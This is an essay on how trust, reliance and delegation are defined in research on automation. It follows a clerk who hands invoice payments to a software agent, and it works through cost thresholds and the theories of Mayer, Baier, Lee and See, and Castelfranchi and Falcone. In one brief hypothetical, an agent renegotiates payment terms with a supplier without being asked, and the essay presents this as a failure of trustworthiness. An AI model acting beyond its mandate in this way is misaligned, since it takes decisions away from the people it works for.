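# Trust as Vulnerability and Delegated Action: What Definitions of Trust Imply for Relying on Automated Systems

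## Trust, reliance and delegation: the basic terms

Trust in automation is a field of research on how, and how well, people decide whether to let a machine act for them. Many of its earlier cases involved autopilots and plant controllers. More recent work also covers software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers in the field use "trust" to mean different things. Some mean accepting that another party could harm the person who trusts, some mean handing over a task, some mean a belief about what the other party will do, and some mean an emotional attitude.

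An invented example helps to distinguish these terms. A clerk pays her firm's invoices. Each one takes 4 euros' worth of her time, she gets 1% of them wrong, and an error costs 200 euros. Suppose a software agent could pay them with an average accuracy of 97%, at no running cost and without taking any of her time. Paying a hundred invoices by hand costs 600 euros on average, 400 for her time and 200 for one error. Using the agent also costs 600 euros on average, for three errors. She would gain by handing over every invoice on which the agent's chance of error is below 3% and paying the others herself, but she cannot tell from the average which invoices those are.

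### Four terms for one decision

Suppose the clerk lets the agent pay tomorrow's invoices while she closes the month's accounts. She has delegated the payments, meaning that she has handed over a task that serves her own goal. She is also relying on the agent, since she has planned her day on the supposition that the payments will go out. According to *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers follow Richard Holton in describing reliance as planning around the supposition that something will happen. A person can plan this way and still doubt that it will happen. Reliance is also broader than delegation. The clerk relies on the electricity staying on, for example, but she hasn't delegated anything to the power company.

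Some definitions of delegation require more than handing over a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a sequence of decisions that allocates a task and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and some mechanism for establishing trust between the parties. By that definition, the clerk may have delegated only in part, because the agent now has the authority to pay but her manager will still hold her accountable for a wrong payment. For most purposes, it is more convenient to define delegation simply as handing over a task, because that leaves open who answers for the result.

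None of this settles whether she trusts the agent. She may have handed over the invoices with a guilty conscience because she had no time at the end of the month, or she may think highly of the agent and still pay by hand because setting it up would take an afternoon. Trust also needs something at stake. The clerk loses 200 euros each time the agent fails, and the literature calls this exposure to loss her vulnerability. Finally, trust needs a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as generally a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. The clerk can trust the agent to copy an amount correctly but distrust it to notice a forged invoice, so whether she trusts it depends on the task.

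Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, the person or machine that the trustor trusts. It consists of whatever makes that trust well placed. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness and point out that a system can have either without the other. Engineers can build an agent that pays invoices correctly, but a clerk may still think it unreliable, because she forms her own impression of it, often from little evidence.

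### From belief to behaviour

The vocabulary for what goes on in the trustor comes mainly from Lee and See (2004). In *Trust in automation*, they reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines, and found definitions that identified trust with quite different parts of a person's psychology. They sorted these definitions using a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. People first form beliefs from experience and available information. Their evaluation of those beliefs, which involves feeling, makes up an attitude. Attitudes shape intentions, which lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

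The clerk might go through all four steps in a day. She reads that the agent gets 97% of payments right and believes it. She feels fairly comfortable with the idea of letting it pay. She decides to hand over tomorrow's invoices. In the morning she does so, unless the login fails and she has to pay them by hand.

Lee and See place trust at the second step and define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where an agent may be a person or a machine that acts on the individual's behalf. They place reliance at the fourth step, as a behaviour. They separate the two because many things besides trust affect what people do, including workload, the effort of switching the machine on, and self-confidence. Operators who are sure of themselves and have little trust in a controller lean towards manual control, while operators who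 doubt themselves lean towards automatic control. An operator who takes over by hand may therefore distrust the machine, or may simply think he is good at the job. If trust were defined as the behaviour, these cases could not be told apart. The claim that trust leads people to rely on machines would also become true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

The four families of definition can be laid along the same sequence, though none of them fits it exactly.

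Definitions of trust as cognition treat it as a kind of belief. The sociologist Bernard Barber's "expectation of technically competent role performance" is an example. Yet Lee and See themselves group expectations with attitudes, and beliefs and attitudes are hard to separate, since someone who expects the payments to go through already views the agent somewhat favourably. The same difficulty arises in questionnaires, where Everett and colleagues note that scales meant to measure trust often include questions about whether a system is reliable, which concern its perceived qualities.

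Trust as affect belongs at the attitude step, because in this scheme an attitude is partly a feeling. But feelings can also influence earlier steps in the sequence. Lee and See hold that emotion influences a person's analysis more strongly than analysis influences emotion. For example, a clerk frightened by one wrong payment will go on to look for errors and interpret what she finds in light of that fear.

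Vulnerability is the least settled term. In the best-known definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See class this willingness as an intention, while other researchers call it an attitude. Roderick Kramer defines trust as a state of vulnerability that comes from depending on others, which Lee and See place at the end of the sequence, with outcomes.

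Definitions of trust as action place trust at the last step, behaviour. This raises two problems. An observer sees the same behaviour whether the clerk handed over the invoices willingly or under orders. Handing over a task also includes deciding to do so, which is an earlier step.

In practice, how much people trust a source and how much they rely on it can differ. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared explanations written by people with explanations generated by AI. The students credited teaching assistants with expertise but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They described AI systems as prone to error but used them heavily, because the systems were available at night and nobody would judge them for asking. Eight volunteers from one discipline cannot establish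 how common this is, and their reliance was self-reported, but their accounts suggest that reliance does not always follow trust. Similarly, in a cross-cultural preprint on moral advice, Everett and colleagues report that participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but adjusted their judgements about as much in response to either.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that used the word "trust" for different things. (XAI is explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people.) Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a machine's predictions, and measured trust as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine. That percentage rose when the display highlighted the relevant words or gave similar examples.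 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm for university admissions reached its decisions, and measured trust with a survey scale. People understood the algorithm better, but their trust did not change. The results conflict if both are about trust, but they may both be right if the first is about reliance and the second is about an attitude.

How researchers define trust determines what they measure, such as answers on a questionnaire or the share of a machine's suggestions that people accept. The definition also affects what designers try to change. Designers who see trust as a belief will work on what users know about the system, but if they see it as an action, they may be satisfied once the agent is on by default and people leave it on.

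### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

More trust or reliance is not always better. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguish the use of automation, meaning that operators choose when to switch it on or off, from three problems they call misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can leave people failing to monitor the machine or making biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

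Lee and See give examples of both operator errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to neglect of the base rate, which is how often the condition the alarm is meant to detect actually occurs. In a hypothetical system where a fault occurs in 10 of every 10,000 hours, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the remaining hours will produce about 100 false alarms for every 10 true ones. Operators may then get into the habit of ignoring the alarm, which is understandable but dangerous.

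Appropriate reliance is the opposite of misuse and disuse, but it can be defined in more than one way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. They favour a demanding definition, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system does not rely on it appropriately, even if the results are good, because they are merely complying.

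That standard suits an adviser whose answer the user sees before deciding, but it suits the clerk badly, because she hands over an invoice before there is any payment to inspect. She can only go by what she knows about the agent and that sort of invoice. If she had good grounds to put the agent's chance of error at 1%, she was right to delegate, even if the agent got this invoice wrong. Lee and See allow for this when they observe that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad. For delegated work, it is more useful to call reliance appropriate when it serves the trustor's goal better than the alternative would, and inappropriate otherwise. By this test, a clerk who delegates every invoice misuses the agent on those it handles worse than she does, counting her time, and a clerk who delegates none leaves it unused on those it handles better. Either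 policy costs 600 euros per hundred invoices, and a clerk can do better only if she can tell the two sorts apart.

Trust is one source of both misuse and disuse, so Lee and See ask designers to aim for calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do, rather than for as much trust as possible. Misuse and disuse can also have other causes, as shown by the students who distrusted AI and used it anyway.

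### What a system can be transparent about

The clerk needs information about the agent to match her trust to it. Transparency is the availability of such information in a form the user can understand. Lee and See distinguish three kinds, which they call purpose, process and performance. They use performance to cover both what the automation has done in the past and what it is doing now, and they add separately that users need to know how circumstances affect its capability. A system may provide any of these without the others, so it is useful to count five kinds: purpose, process, past performance, current performance, and the effect of circumstances on capability.

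| Kind of transparency | What the user can learn | The clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the designers built the system for | Its makers meant it to pay approved invoices, not to detect fraud |
| Workings | How the system arrives at a result | It compares each invoice with the order and pays if the amounts agree |
| Track record | How well the system has done so far | It has paid 97% of past invoices correctly |
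| Limits | Where the system does worse than usual | It makes more errors on certain kinds of invoice |
| Current activity | What the system is doing or about to do | It is preparing a payment to a particular supplier |

An explanation, in the narrow sense of stated reasons for a particular output, is one form of transparency about how a system works. If the agent reports that it held back a payment because the amount differed from the order, the clerk learns something about that payment but not how often the agent is wrong.

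People also infer one kind of information from another. According to Lee and See, operators who watch a machine perform draw conclusions about how it works, and from those they infer what its designers intended. The inference can also run the other way. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. Like them, new users often have a statement of purpose but little or no record to check it against.

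Some features of a display raise trust without revealing anything that matters. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people that Lee and See cite, a website's credibility depended heavily on things like its speed of response, a street address and photographs of the organisation. Providing useful information can also mean giving up some performance, because the algorithms that perform best are sometimes very hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler and less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice, because its users can tell when to rely on it.

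## Trust as accepting vulnerability

However much the clerk learns about the agent, some chance of a wrong payment remains. Many researchers define trust as her willingness to accept that risk. The definition they cite most often comes from a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor. This willingness must hold whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the other party.

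### The definition and its grounds

Mayer and colleagues regard vulnerability as their main addition to earlier definitions of trust, several of which came close to equating trust with predictability. They give the counterexample of a boss who punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict this, so nobody risks telling him anything. They do not trust him, because they are unwilling to make themselves vulnerable to him.

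The expectation matters because distrust can leave people vulnerable too. Kirton points out in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* that someone who suspects a partner of cheating can still feel betrayed when the suspicion proves right. Vulnerability alone therefore cannot distinguish trust from distrust, and the difference has to lie in whether the person expects things to go well. Denise Rousseau and colleagues included this expectation in their widely cited 1998 definition of trust as an "intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what another party intends or does.

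Mayer and colleagues trace the expectation to three properties that the trustor perceives in the trustee. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust a good analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so a trustee who consistently put profit before everything else would usually lack it.

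These properties can vary separately. An employee's mentor may be skilled and honest but feel no attachment to her. She may then hesitate to tell him about her mistakes, since he might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. A kind mentor who does not understand how the organisation works could also damage her career. When the trustor knows little about the trustee, her trust depends more on her general propensity to trust, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait.

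They treat perceived risk separately, as the trustor's beliefs about possible gains and losses for reasons unconnected with this particular trustee. In their model, the trustor takes the risk if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. They give no unit for that comparison, but one way to read it is in terms of average cost, using the clerk's figures. Suppose the clerk puts the agent's chance of error on a certain invoice at 2.5%. Letting the agent pay then costs 5 euros on average, against 6 euros by hand, so she delegates. If a penalty clause raised the cost of an error on that invoice to 400 euros, the agent's average cost would be 10 euros and hers 8, so she would pay it herself, even though her opinion of the agent had not changed.

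### Why there must be something to lose

The argument for treating vulnerability as essential to trust is that nobody would need to trust someone who was guaranteed to come through, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee appears to trust his colleague, but he sees little risk in working with him. Similarly, if the clerk's bank rejected every payment that did not match an order, she would not need to trust the agent to match payments to orders.

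The more completely the clerk trusts the agent, the less likely she thinks a wrong payment is. If she were certain of the agent, she would see no risk, and if trust requires perceived risk, she would no longer be trusting it. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, avoids this problem by describing trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". On this view, the trustee only has to be able to do harm, however unlikely the trustor thinks it is. It is odd to attribute ill will to a payment program, but the distinction between possible and expected harm also applies to machines. The clerk is vulnerable as long as the agent can send the money, even if she never considers that a payment might go wrong.

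### Leaving the trustee room to decide

For Baier, to trust is to put something one cares about within other people's reach by letting them take care of it, with some discretion over how they do so. A reader of her paper objected that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that even this errand can call for judgement. She noted that mailboxes in Washington were sealed on Inauguration Day as a security precaution, and that in such a case a parent trusts the child to bring the letter home and not to leave it on the ledge.

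The clerk's agent also has a simple task, to pay an invoice if the amount matches the order. But if a long-standing supplier sends an invoice with new bank details, that instruction does not settle whether to pay, and the agent must use its discretion. That discretion has limits. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. This is a failure of trustworthiness, however kindly he meant it. An agent that renegotiated payment terms with a supplier without being asked would fail the clerk in the same way.

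According to Baier, discretion creates a special vulnerability because the trustor may not notice the harm. A client who leaves a repair to a plumber's judgement cannot easily tell bad luck from negligence, and a dishonest plumber can pass off negligence as bad luck. She doubts that anyone can have the benefits of discretion without this danger. A machine can cause unnoticed harm without any dishonesty. If the agent pays a plausible but wrong account, the clerk may find out only when the supplier complains, and by then the agent may have repeated the mistake. The figure of 200 euros per error depends on someone eventually finding each error.

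### Checking and insurance

If trust means accepting vulnerability, whatever removes the vulnerability should leave less room for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to monitoring and constraining the trusted person, though it suggests that these may reduce the room for trust only past some threshold. It quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who holds that trust is relevant before one can monitor what others do. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James 2001) models a person who either trusts or monitors someone acting for them, depending on how tempted that someone is to exploit the trust. In her 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier likewise calls trust "an alternative to vigilance".

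Yet Baier does not think a single check ends trust. She observes that people usually check some of what they ask of others and leave the rest alone, and she thinks it would usually be foolish not to. Parents with a new babysitter may sensibly arrange to telephone during the evening, but a builder whose client stands over her and queries every move may well refuse to finish the job. On this account, trust requires a willingness to wait a while before asking how things have gone. A clerk who reviews the agent's payments at five o'clock has therefore trusted it since the morning.

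Mayer and colleagues' definition leads to a similar answer for a different reason. They count monitoring as a lack of risk-taking and advise researchers to score it negatively when measuring risk-taking. But they regard risk-taking as an outcome of trust, and they define trust itself as a willingness that holds regardless of the ability to monitor. Whether the clerk trusts the agent therefore depends on whether she would have handed over the invoices with no way of checking them. If she would have, and she checks only because the auditors insist, she may trust the agent as much as a colleague who never checks does.

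The timing of a check also affects how vulnerable she is. If she reads the log after the agent has made its payments, she can stop it from repeating a mistake but may already have lost 200 euros on the first one. If she approves every payment in advance, the agent can lose her money only through errors she overlooks, and it is hard to say what she still trusts it to do beyond typing in the details. Nobody has quantified how much checking leaves too little vulnerability for trust, but the threshold is probably closer to approving every payment than to reading the log in the afternoon.

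Insurance, by contrast, changes who pays for the agent's errors but not how the agent behaves. Suppose an insurer refunds 150 of the 200 euros lost on each wrong payment and charges 4.50 euros per invoice, its average payout at a 3% error rate. The clerk's average cost is still 6 euros per invoice (the premium plus 1.50 euros of uninsured loss), but an error now costs her only 50 euros on top of the premium. If she would have delegated without the policy, she trusts the agent as before and risks less. If she delegates only because of the policy, she is willing to be vulnerable to a loss of 50 euros but not 200. With a policy that covered the full loss, she would have no money at stake in the agent's performance. She would depend on the insurer instead, and Baier notes that people who buy protection still have to ask which guards and insurers deserve their trust.

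Some reasons for thinking supervision damages trust apply only to people. Mayer and colleagues cite the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who suggested that closely watched employees may take the surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate, which gives the supervisor a reason to keep watching. Baier objects to surprise visits to a babysitter because they are offensive. The clerk need not worry about offending a payment program, although checking it still takes time. Another point from Mayer and colleagues also applies to machines. Under a strict control system, people may attribute good conduct to the controls and learn little about the trustee. If the bank blocks payments to unknown accounts, the clerk learns little from a month without errors about what the program would do without the block.

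### Vulnerability that nobody chose

Many people are vulnerable to systems they never agreed to use. Suppose a welfare office uses software to score applications for a benefit. A claimant may lose her income if the score is wrong, and she has no other office to go to. It would be strange to say she trusts the software merely because it can harm her.

Defenders of the view can reply that vulnerability amounts to trust only when a person accepts it. Mayer and colleagues say that people may cooperate without trust when they have no alternative. Baier illustrates the same point with a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. People may have to keep buying there, but they do so with suspicion and anxiety, relying on the shop without trusting it.

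That reply works, but it relies heavily on acceptance, and it is not obvious what acceptance involves. It cannot require a free choice, at least for Baier, since her central example of trust includes infants, who depend entirely on their parents and cannot decide to do otherwise. She adds that such dependence does not automatically produce trust. The claimant might therefore trust the software even though she had no say in it, if she expected it to treat her properly and felt no need to protect herself against it. Her application for the benefit is not evidence either way, and an office could not cite the number of applications as proof of public trust in its software, because the applicants had nowhere else to apply.

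The opposite difficulty is that some people seem to trust without feeling at risk, and proponents of the view disagree about these cases. Mayer and colleagues require the trustor to recognise the risk. They follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguishes trust from confidence, which is the attitude of someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon and never considers the alternative. Baier allows for unconscious trust and compares trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

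Suppose the firm switched the agent on by default and the clerk has never thought about its errors. Luhmann would say she has confidence in it, while Baier could say she trusts it. Luhmann's stricter usage is more helpful for a decision about delegation, since a clerk who has not noticed a risk cannot weigh it. But it leaves out much of people's everyday reliance on machines that usually work. It may also complicate measurement, because asking the clerk in a questionnaire how willing she is to risk a wrong payment could make her think of that risk for the first time.

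Another objection is that being willing to be vulnerable is different from being vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues accept this and make it part of their theory. They write that a person can trust without risking anything, but has to take a risk to act on that trust. The clerk may be willing to take the risk even on a day when a failed login prevents her from doing so. This distinction makes trust hard to observe. Mayer and colleagues call it the most problematic part of their model to measure, and propose surveys that ask about willingness directly. But the clerk risks nothing by answering such a survey, and she might answer differently with real invoices in front of her.

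### Weighing an attitude against a risk

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) starts from the gap between what people say and what they do. A driver may say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route and then stay on her usual road. Wisniewski and colleagues think that "trust" covers two things. One is the driver's favourable opinion of the system, an attitude, which is what Lee and See call trust. The other is her willingness to follow its route, an intention, which is what Wisniewski and colleagues take Mayer, Davis and Schoorman to mean by trust. The model in *Trust Us* joins the two. A person weighs the attitude, renamed perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk and decides whether to trust.

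They describe both inputs, trustworthiness and risk, as spreads of possible outcomes, good and bad, each with its own probability. Trustworthiness covers the outcomes if the person uses the system, and risk covers the outcomes if she does not. Each has an actual and a perceived version. Trust is appropriate when the person makes the decision that the actual outcomes would support.

This model explains how someone can judge a machine correctly and still misuse it. Suppose the agent has a 4% chance of error on a particular invoice and the clerk knows it. Delegating costs 8 euros on average. Paying the invoice by hand would cost 6 euros, but she underrates herself and thinks she gets 3% of invoices wrong, so she expects it to cost 10 euros. She delegates and loses 2 euros on average, and better information about the agent would not have helped her because she had already judged it correctly.

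Wisniewski and colleagues propose this model but report no data to test it. It also differs from the older theory more than they suggest. In Mayer and colleagues' 1995 theory, trust is something a person weighs against risk before she acts, whereas in the 2024 model it is the decision that follows the weighing. If a penalty clause leads the clerk to take back an invoice, she still trusts the agent as much as before under the 1995 theory, but under the 2024 model she has decided not to trust it with that invoice. Risk also means different things in the two. For Mayer and colleagues, high perceived risk discourages a person from acting on her trust. In the newer model, the risk is that of doing without the machine, so a driver who sees a high risk of delay on her usual road has more reason to follow the navigation system. Researchers who ask people about "perceived risk" need to say which meaning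 they intend, because the two predict opposite effects.

### The machine, its makers and whoever bears the loss

The example has so far counted the 200 euros as the clerk's own loss. In most firms the employer would bear it, a supplier might wait for its money, and the clerk would get the blame. Handing over a hundred invoices keeps the total at 600 euros but changes who pays. The clerk gets back time worth 400 euros, while the cost of errors rises from 200 to 600 euros and falls on the firm. If she makes this decision alone, most of the vulnerability she accepts is someone else's. Mayer and colleagues limit their theory to one trustor and one trustee, so it offers little guidance on such cases. For the benefit claimant, the decision and the risk are fully separate, since the office decides to use the software and she loses her income if it fails.

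Mayer and colleagues apply their definition only when the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, for example, but does not trust it. Because the restriction depends on perception, a clerk who thinks the agent makes decisions could trust it, while a colleague who thinks of it as a tool would only be taking a risk. This seems a weak basis for treating them differently if they hand over the same invoices with the same expectations. Wisniewski and colleagues apply the definition to car navigation without the restriction.

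Of the three grounds for trust, ability transfers to a machine most easily, since a machine's skill, like an analyst's, can be confined to one domain. Integrity transfers in part. According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge integrity partly by whether a party's actions match its words, but this consistency is not enough, since a party may be consistently self-serving. The clerk can test the agent's consistency by comparing the payments it reports with those on the bank statement. Judging whether the agent's built-in rules are acceptable, for example whether they favour suppliers who pay its maker a commission, means judging the people who wrote them.

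Benevolence is harder to find in either the agent or its maker. It involves wanting to do the trustor good and having some attachment to her in particular. A user may perceive this in a machine that addresses her kindly, and in the theory such perceptions produce trust, but the machine may have no such wish or attachment. The makers can want to do her good, but a company with thousands of customers has no particular attachment to one clerk. Baier's shopkeeper is probably the closest comparison. His customers rely on his concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoners, and they may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that requires little sacrifice from him. Baier explicitly allows that a trustee can be a firm, so the clerk can trust the agent's maker in this limited way whatever she thinks of the agent. She has reason to consider whether she does, because the maker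 can change the agent's behaviour with an update, and the record on which she based her judgement would then describe a different program.

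## Trust as handing over an action

The clerk risks nothing until she lets the agent pay an invoice, whatever she thinks of it and its maker. Some researchers therefore look for trust in what people do. They can observe an action, and the person loses something if it goes wrong, whereas anyone can tick "I trust this system" on a questionnaire without risk. The consequences also depend on the action alone. A wrong payment costs 200 euros whether the clerk delegated it confidently or with misgivings.

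Definitions of this kind usually include a mental element as well. The psychologist Morton Deutsch held in 1958 that a person trusts in an event if he expects it and therefore does something that will hurt him more if he is wrong than help him if he is right. The clerk meets this definition because a correct payment by the agent saves her about 6 euros and a wrong one costs her 200. A narrower definition, associated with the sociologist Diego Gambetta, adds that the trustor must, by acting on her expectation, give the trustee a selfish reason to let her down. The clerk could not trust the agent in this sense, because a payment program gains nothing by sending the money to the wrong place.

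Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, reject both restrictions. They accept that a bigger risk calls for more trust, but see no reason why small risks should call for none. They also point out that people who carry out a joint plan rely on each other even when nobody would gain by defecting. Being trusted sometimes even gives the trustee a reason to perform, because it is a chance to show what he can do.

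### Beliefs, a decision and an act

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish trust from delegation but link the two, calling trust "the mental counter-part of delegation". On their view, to trust the agent, the clerk must first have a goal, such as getting the invoice paid. She must then believe that the agent can pay it (competence) and will do so (disposition). She must also believe that she needs the agent, or is at least better off relying on it (dependence), and that the invoice will get paid as a result (fulfilment).

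If the trustee has a mind, the trustor must also believe that the trustee intends to do the task, will not change his mind, and is confident he can do it, since it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself. These beliefs do not apply to a payment program, or apply only figuratively. Castelfranchi and Falcone's account still covers such a program, because it requires goals and beliefs of the trustor but not of the trustee. Their earlier paper, *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998), starts from people's reliance on objects and tools and works up to trust between people. (MAS are multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people interact.) Mayer and colleagues' theory, by contrast, excludes trustees that the trustor does not see as acting with volition.

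*Transitivity in Trust*, a later paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi, explicitly separates trust into layers: an attitude towards the trustee, a decision to rely on them, the act of relying, and the social relation that follows. Unlike the attitude, the decision does not come in degrees. However sure the clerk is of the agent, she either gives it the invoice or keeps it.

### Measuring the degree of trust

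In their 2000 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust from how certain the trustor is of three things:

degree of trust = certainty about opportunity × certainty about ability × certainty that the trustee will act

Opportunity means that outside conditions allow the task to succeed. For a trustee with a mind, the last term is the trustor's certainty that the trustee intends to act multiplied by her certainty that he will persist. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and the formula assumes they are independent.

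If the clerk treats these certainties as probabilities, she can apply the formula to an invoice. Say she is 99% sure that the scan is legible and the bank's connection is working, 99% sure that the agent can match and copy the details, and 99% sure that it will finish the job once it starts. Her degree of trust is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or just over 97%. Assuming that every kind of failure costs the same, the chance of failure is just below the 3% at which she would do as well paying by hand. If she were only 98% sure of the connection and the scan, her degree of trust would fall to about 96% and she should pay the invoice by hand.

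Multiplying is right only if the doubts are separate. If poor scans are the main reason she doubts both opportunity and ability, she has counted the same failures twice. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi claim only that the degree of trust is some function of the three certainties that preserves their order, so more certainty about one of them never lowers the degree of trust.

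The breakdown is meant to answer the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commerce if it only stands for a calculated risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would be redundant if trust were just a subjective probability, but they think people need to know what the probability is based on. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father will ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than how likely the boy is to assault her, because he needs grounds for an estimate.

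The grounds for a low estimate also affect what to do about it. A clerk who worries about the bank's connection should get it fixed, since a better agent would not help, but she does need a better agent if she worries about the agent's matching. The grounds may also change people's decisions when the odds are the same. Someone might rely on a brilliant colleague for a nearly impossible task but not on a mediocre one for an easy task, or the other way round.

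This is a good reply to Williamson, but it matters less when the clerk has a record of thousands of similar payments and nothing has changed. The success rate may then be all she needs to decide about the next payment. She needs the breakdown once the bank, the invoices or the program changes.

### When delegation pays

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, the decision to delegate depends on the trustor's attitude to risk as well as her degree of trust, since two people with identical beliefs may decide differently. The model includes a limit on acceptable damage, because some losses may be so large that a person will not risk them at any odds or for any gain. A clerk might refuse to delegate a payment that could bankrupt the firm, however accurate the agent. Below that limit, Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a person has enough trust to delegate when the risk she accepts in case of failure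 is smaller than the utility she expects from success. They add that the full comparison has to include the alternatives, such as using another trustee or doing the task in some other way.

For the clerk, the alternative is to pay the invoice herself, at a cost of 4 euros of her time plus a 1% chance of an error. The agent's only cost is its own chance of error. If an error costs L euros and the agent's accuracy on the invoice is a, delegation pays when

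(1 − a) × L < 4 + 0.01 × L

which is the same as

a > 0.99 − 4/L

If an error costs 200 euros, the agent is worth using when its accuracy exceeds 97%, which is the clerk's 99% minus 4/200. It can be less accurate than the clerk because it saves 4 euros of her time. That saving offsets two percentage points of accuracy when an error costs 200 euros, but only 0.2 points when it costs 2,000.

| Cost of an error | Average cost of paying by hand | Accuracy the agent must exceed |
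|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 5 euros | 95% |
| 200 euros | 6 euros | 97% |
| 400 euros | 8 euros | 98% |
| 2,000 euros | 24 euros | 98.8% |

The threshold applies to the invoice in front of her, not to the agent's average.

*Transitivity in Trust* uses a simpler rule, in which a person trusts when her degree of trust exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.55, for example, a degree of 0.6 is enough. For simplicity, Falcone and Castelfranchi assume that the threshold depends only on the trustor's character, such as whether she is prudent or reckless, and that outside circumstances affect the degree of trust instead. The clerk's figures do not fit this assumption. When the cost of an error rises from 200 to 2,000 euros, the accuracy she should require rises from 97% to 98.8%, although her character and her beliefs about the agent stay the same.

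Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish two mistakes that both look like trusting too much. A trustor may overrate the trustee, or may judge him correctly but accept too much risk. A clerk who risks 2,000 euros by delegating to an agent that is 97% accurate may be making either mistake, and her decision alone does not show which. The two mistakes need different remedies, because better information about the agent would help her only if she has overrated it.

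### When the agent delegates in turn

The person or program that takes on a task may pass part of it to someone else. The clerk's agent might, for instance, send each scanned invoice to another company's program to read the amount. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that the first trustor's trust often does not carry over to the new trustee. Being good at a task is a different skill from being good at choosing others to do it, so a patient who trusts her doctor, and knows that the doctor trusts a certain mechanic, has reason to trust the mechanic only if she thinks the doctor is a good judge of mechanics.

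The new trustee may also perform well only for the party that chose him. In their example, John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and Mary gives the registrations to Peter. Peter may work hard because he is Mary's friend, and Mary may be ready to step in if he falls behind. If John hires Peter himself, he can't count on either. Software has no friendships, but the clerk's agent may still step in as Mary might, catching the reading program's mistakes by comparing the amount it receives with the order. The clerk would lose that protection if she used the reading program on its own.

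### Delegation without supervision

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo puts more weight on what trust does for the trustor. *Modelling trust in artificial agents* begins with trust between programs, because they have no feelings and their designers determine how they choose. Taddeo asks how a perfectly rational program would select another to do a task for it. The first program would calculate the other's success rate at similar tasks and compare it with a threshold, set above the point where the first program would do equally well by acting itself. In the clerk example that point is 97%, so an agent that is exactly 97% accurate on an invoice would not qualify.

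Taddeo then defines trust as a property of a relation, not a relation itself. When a buyer purchases something from a seller, the purchase is the relation, and trust is a property it may or may not have. A purchase with trust takes less effort because the buyer does not spend time investigating the seller. More generally, the trustor saves effort by neither doing the task herself nor supervising whoever does it. In an example from Taddeo's *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed. Bob trusts her, so he starts looking for another store instead of walking over to check or asking how she knows.

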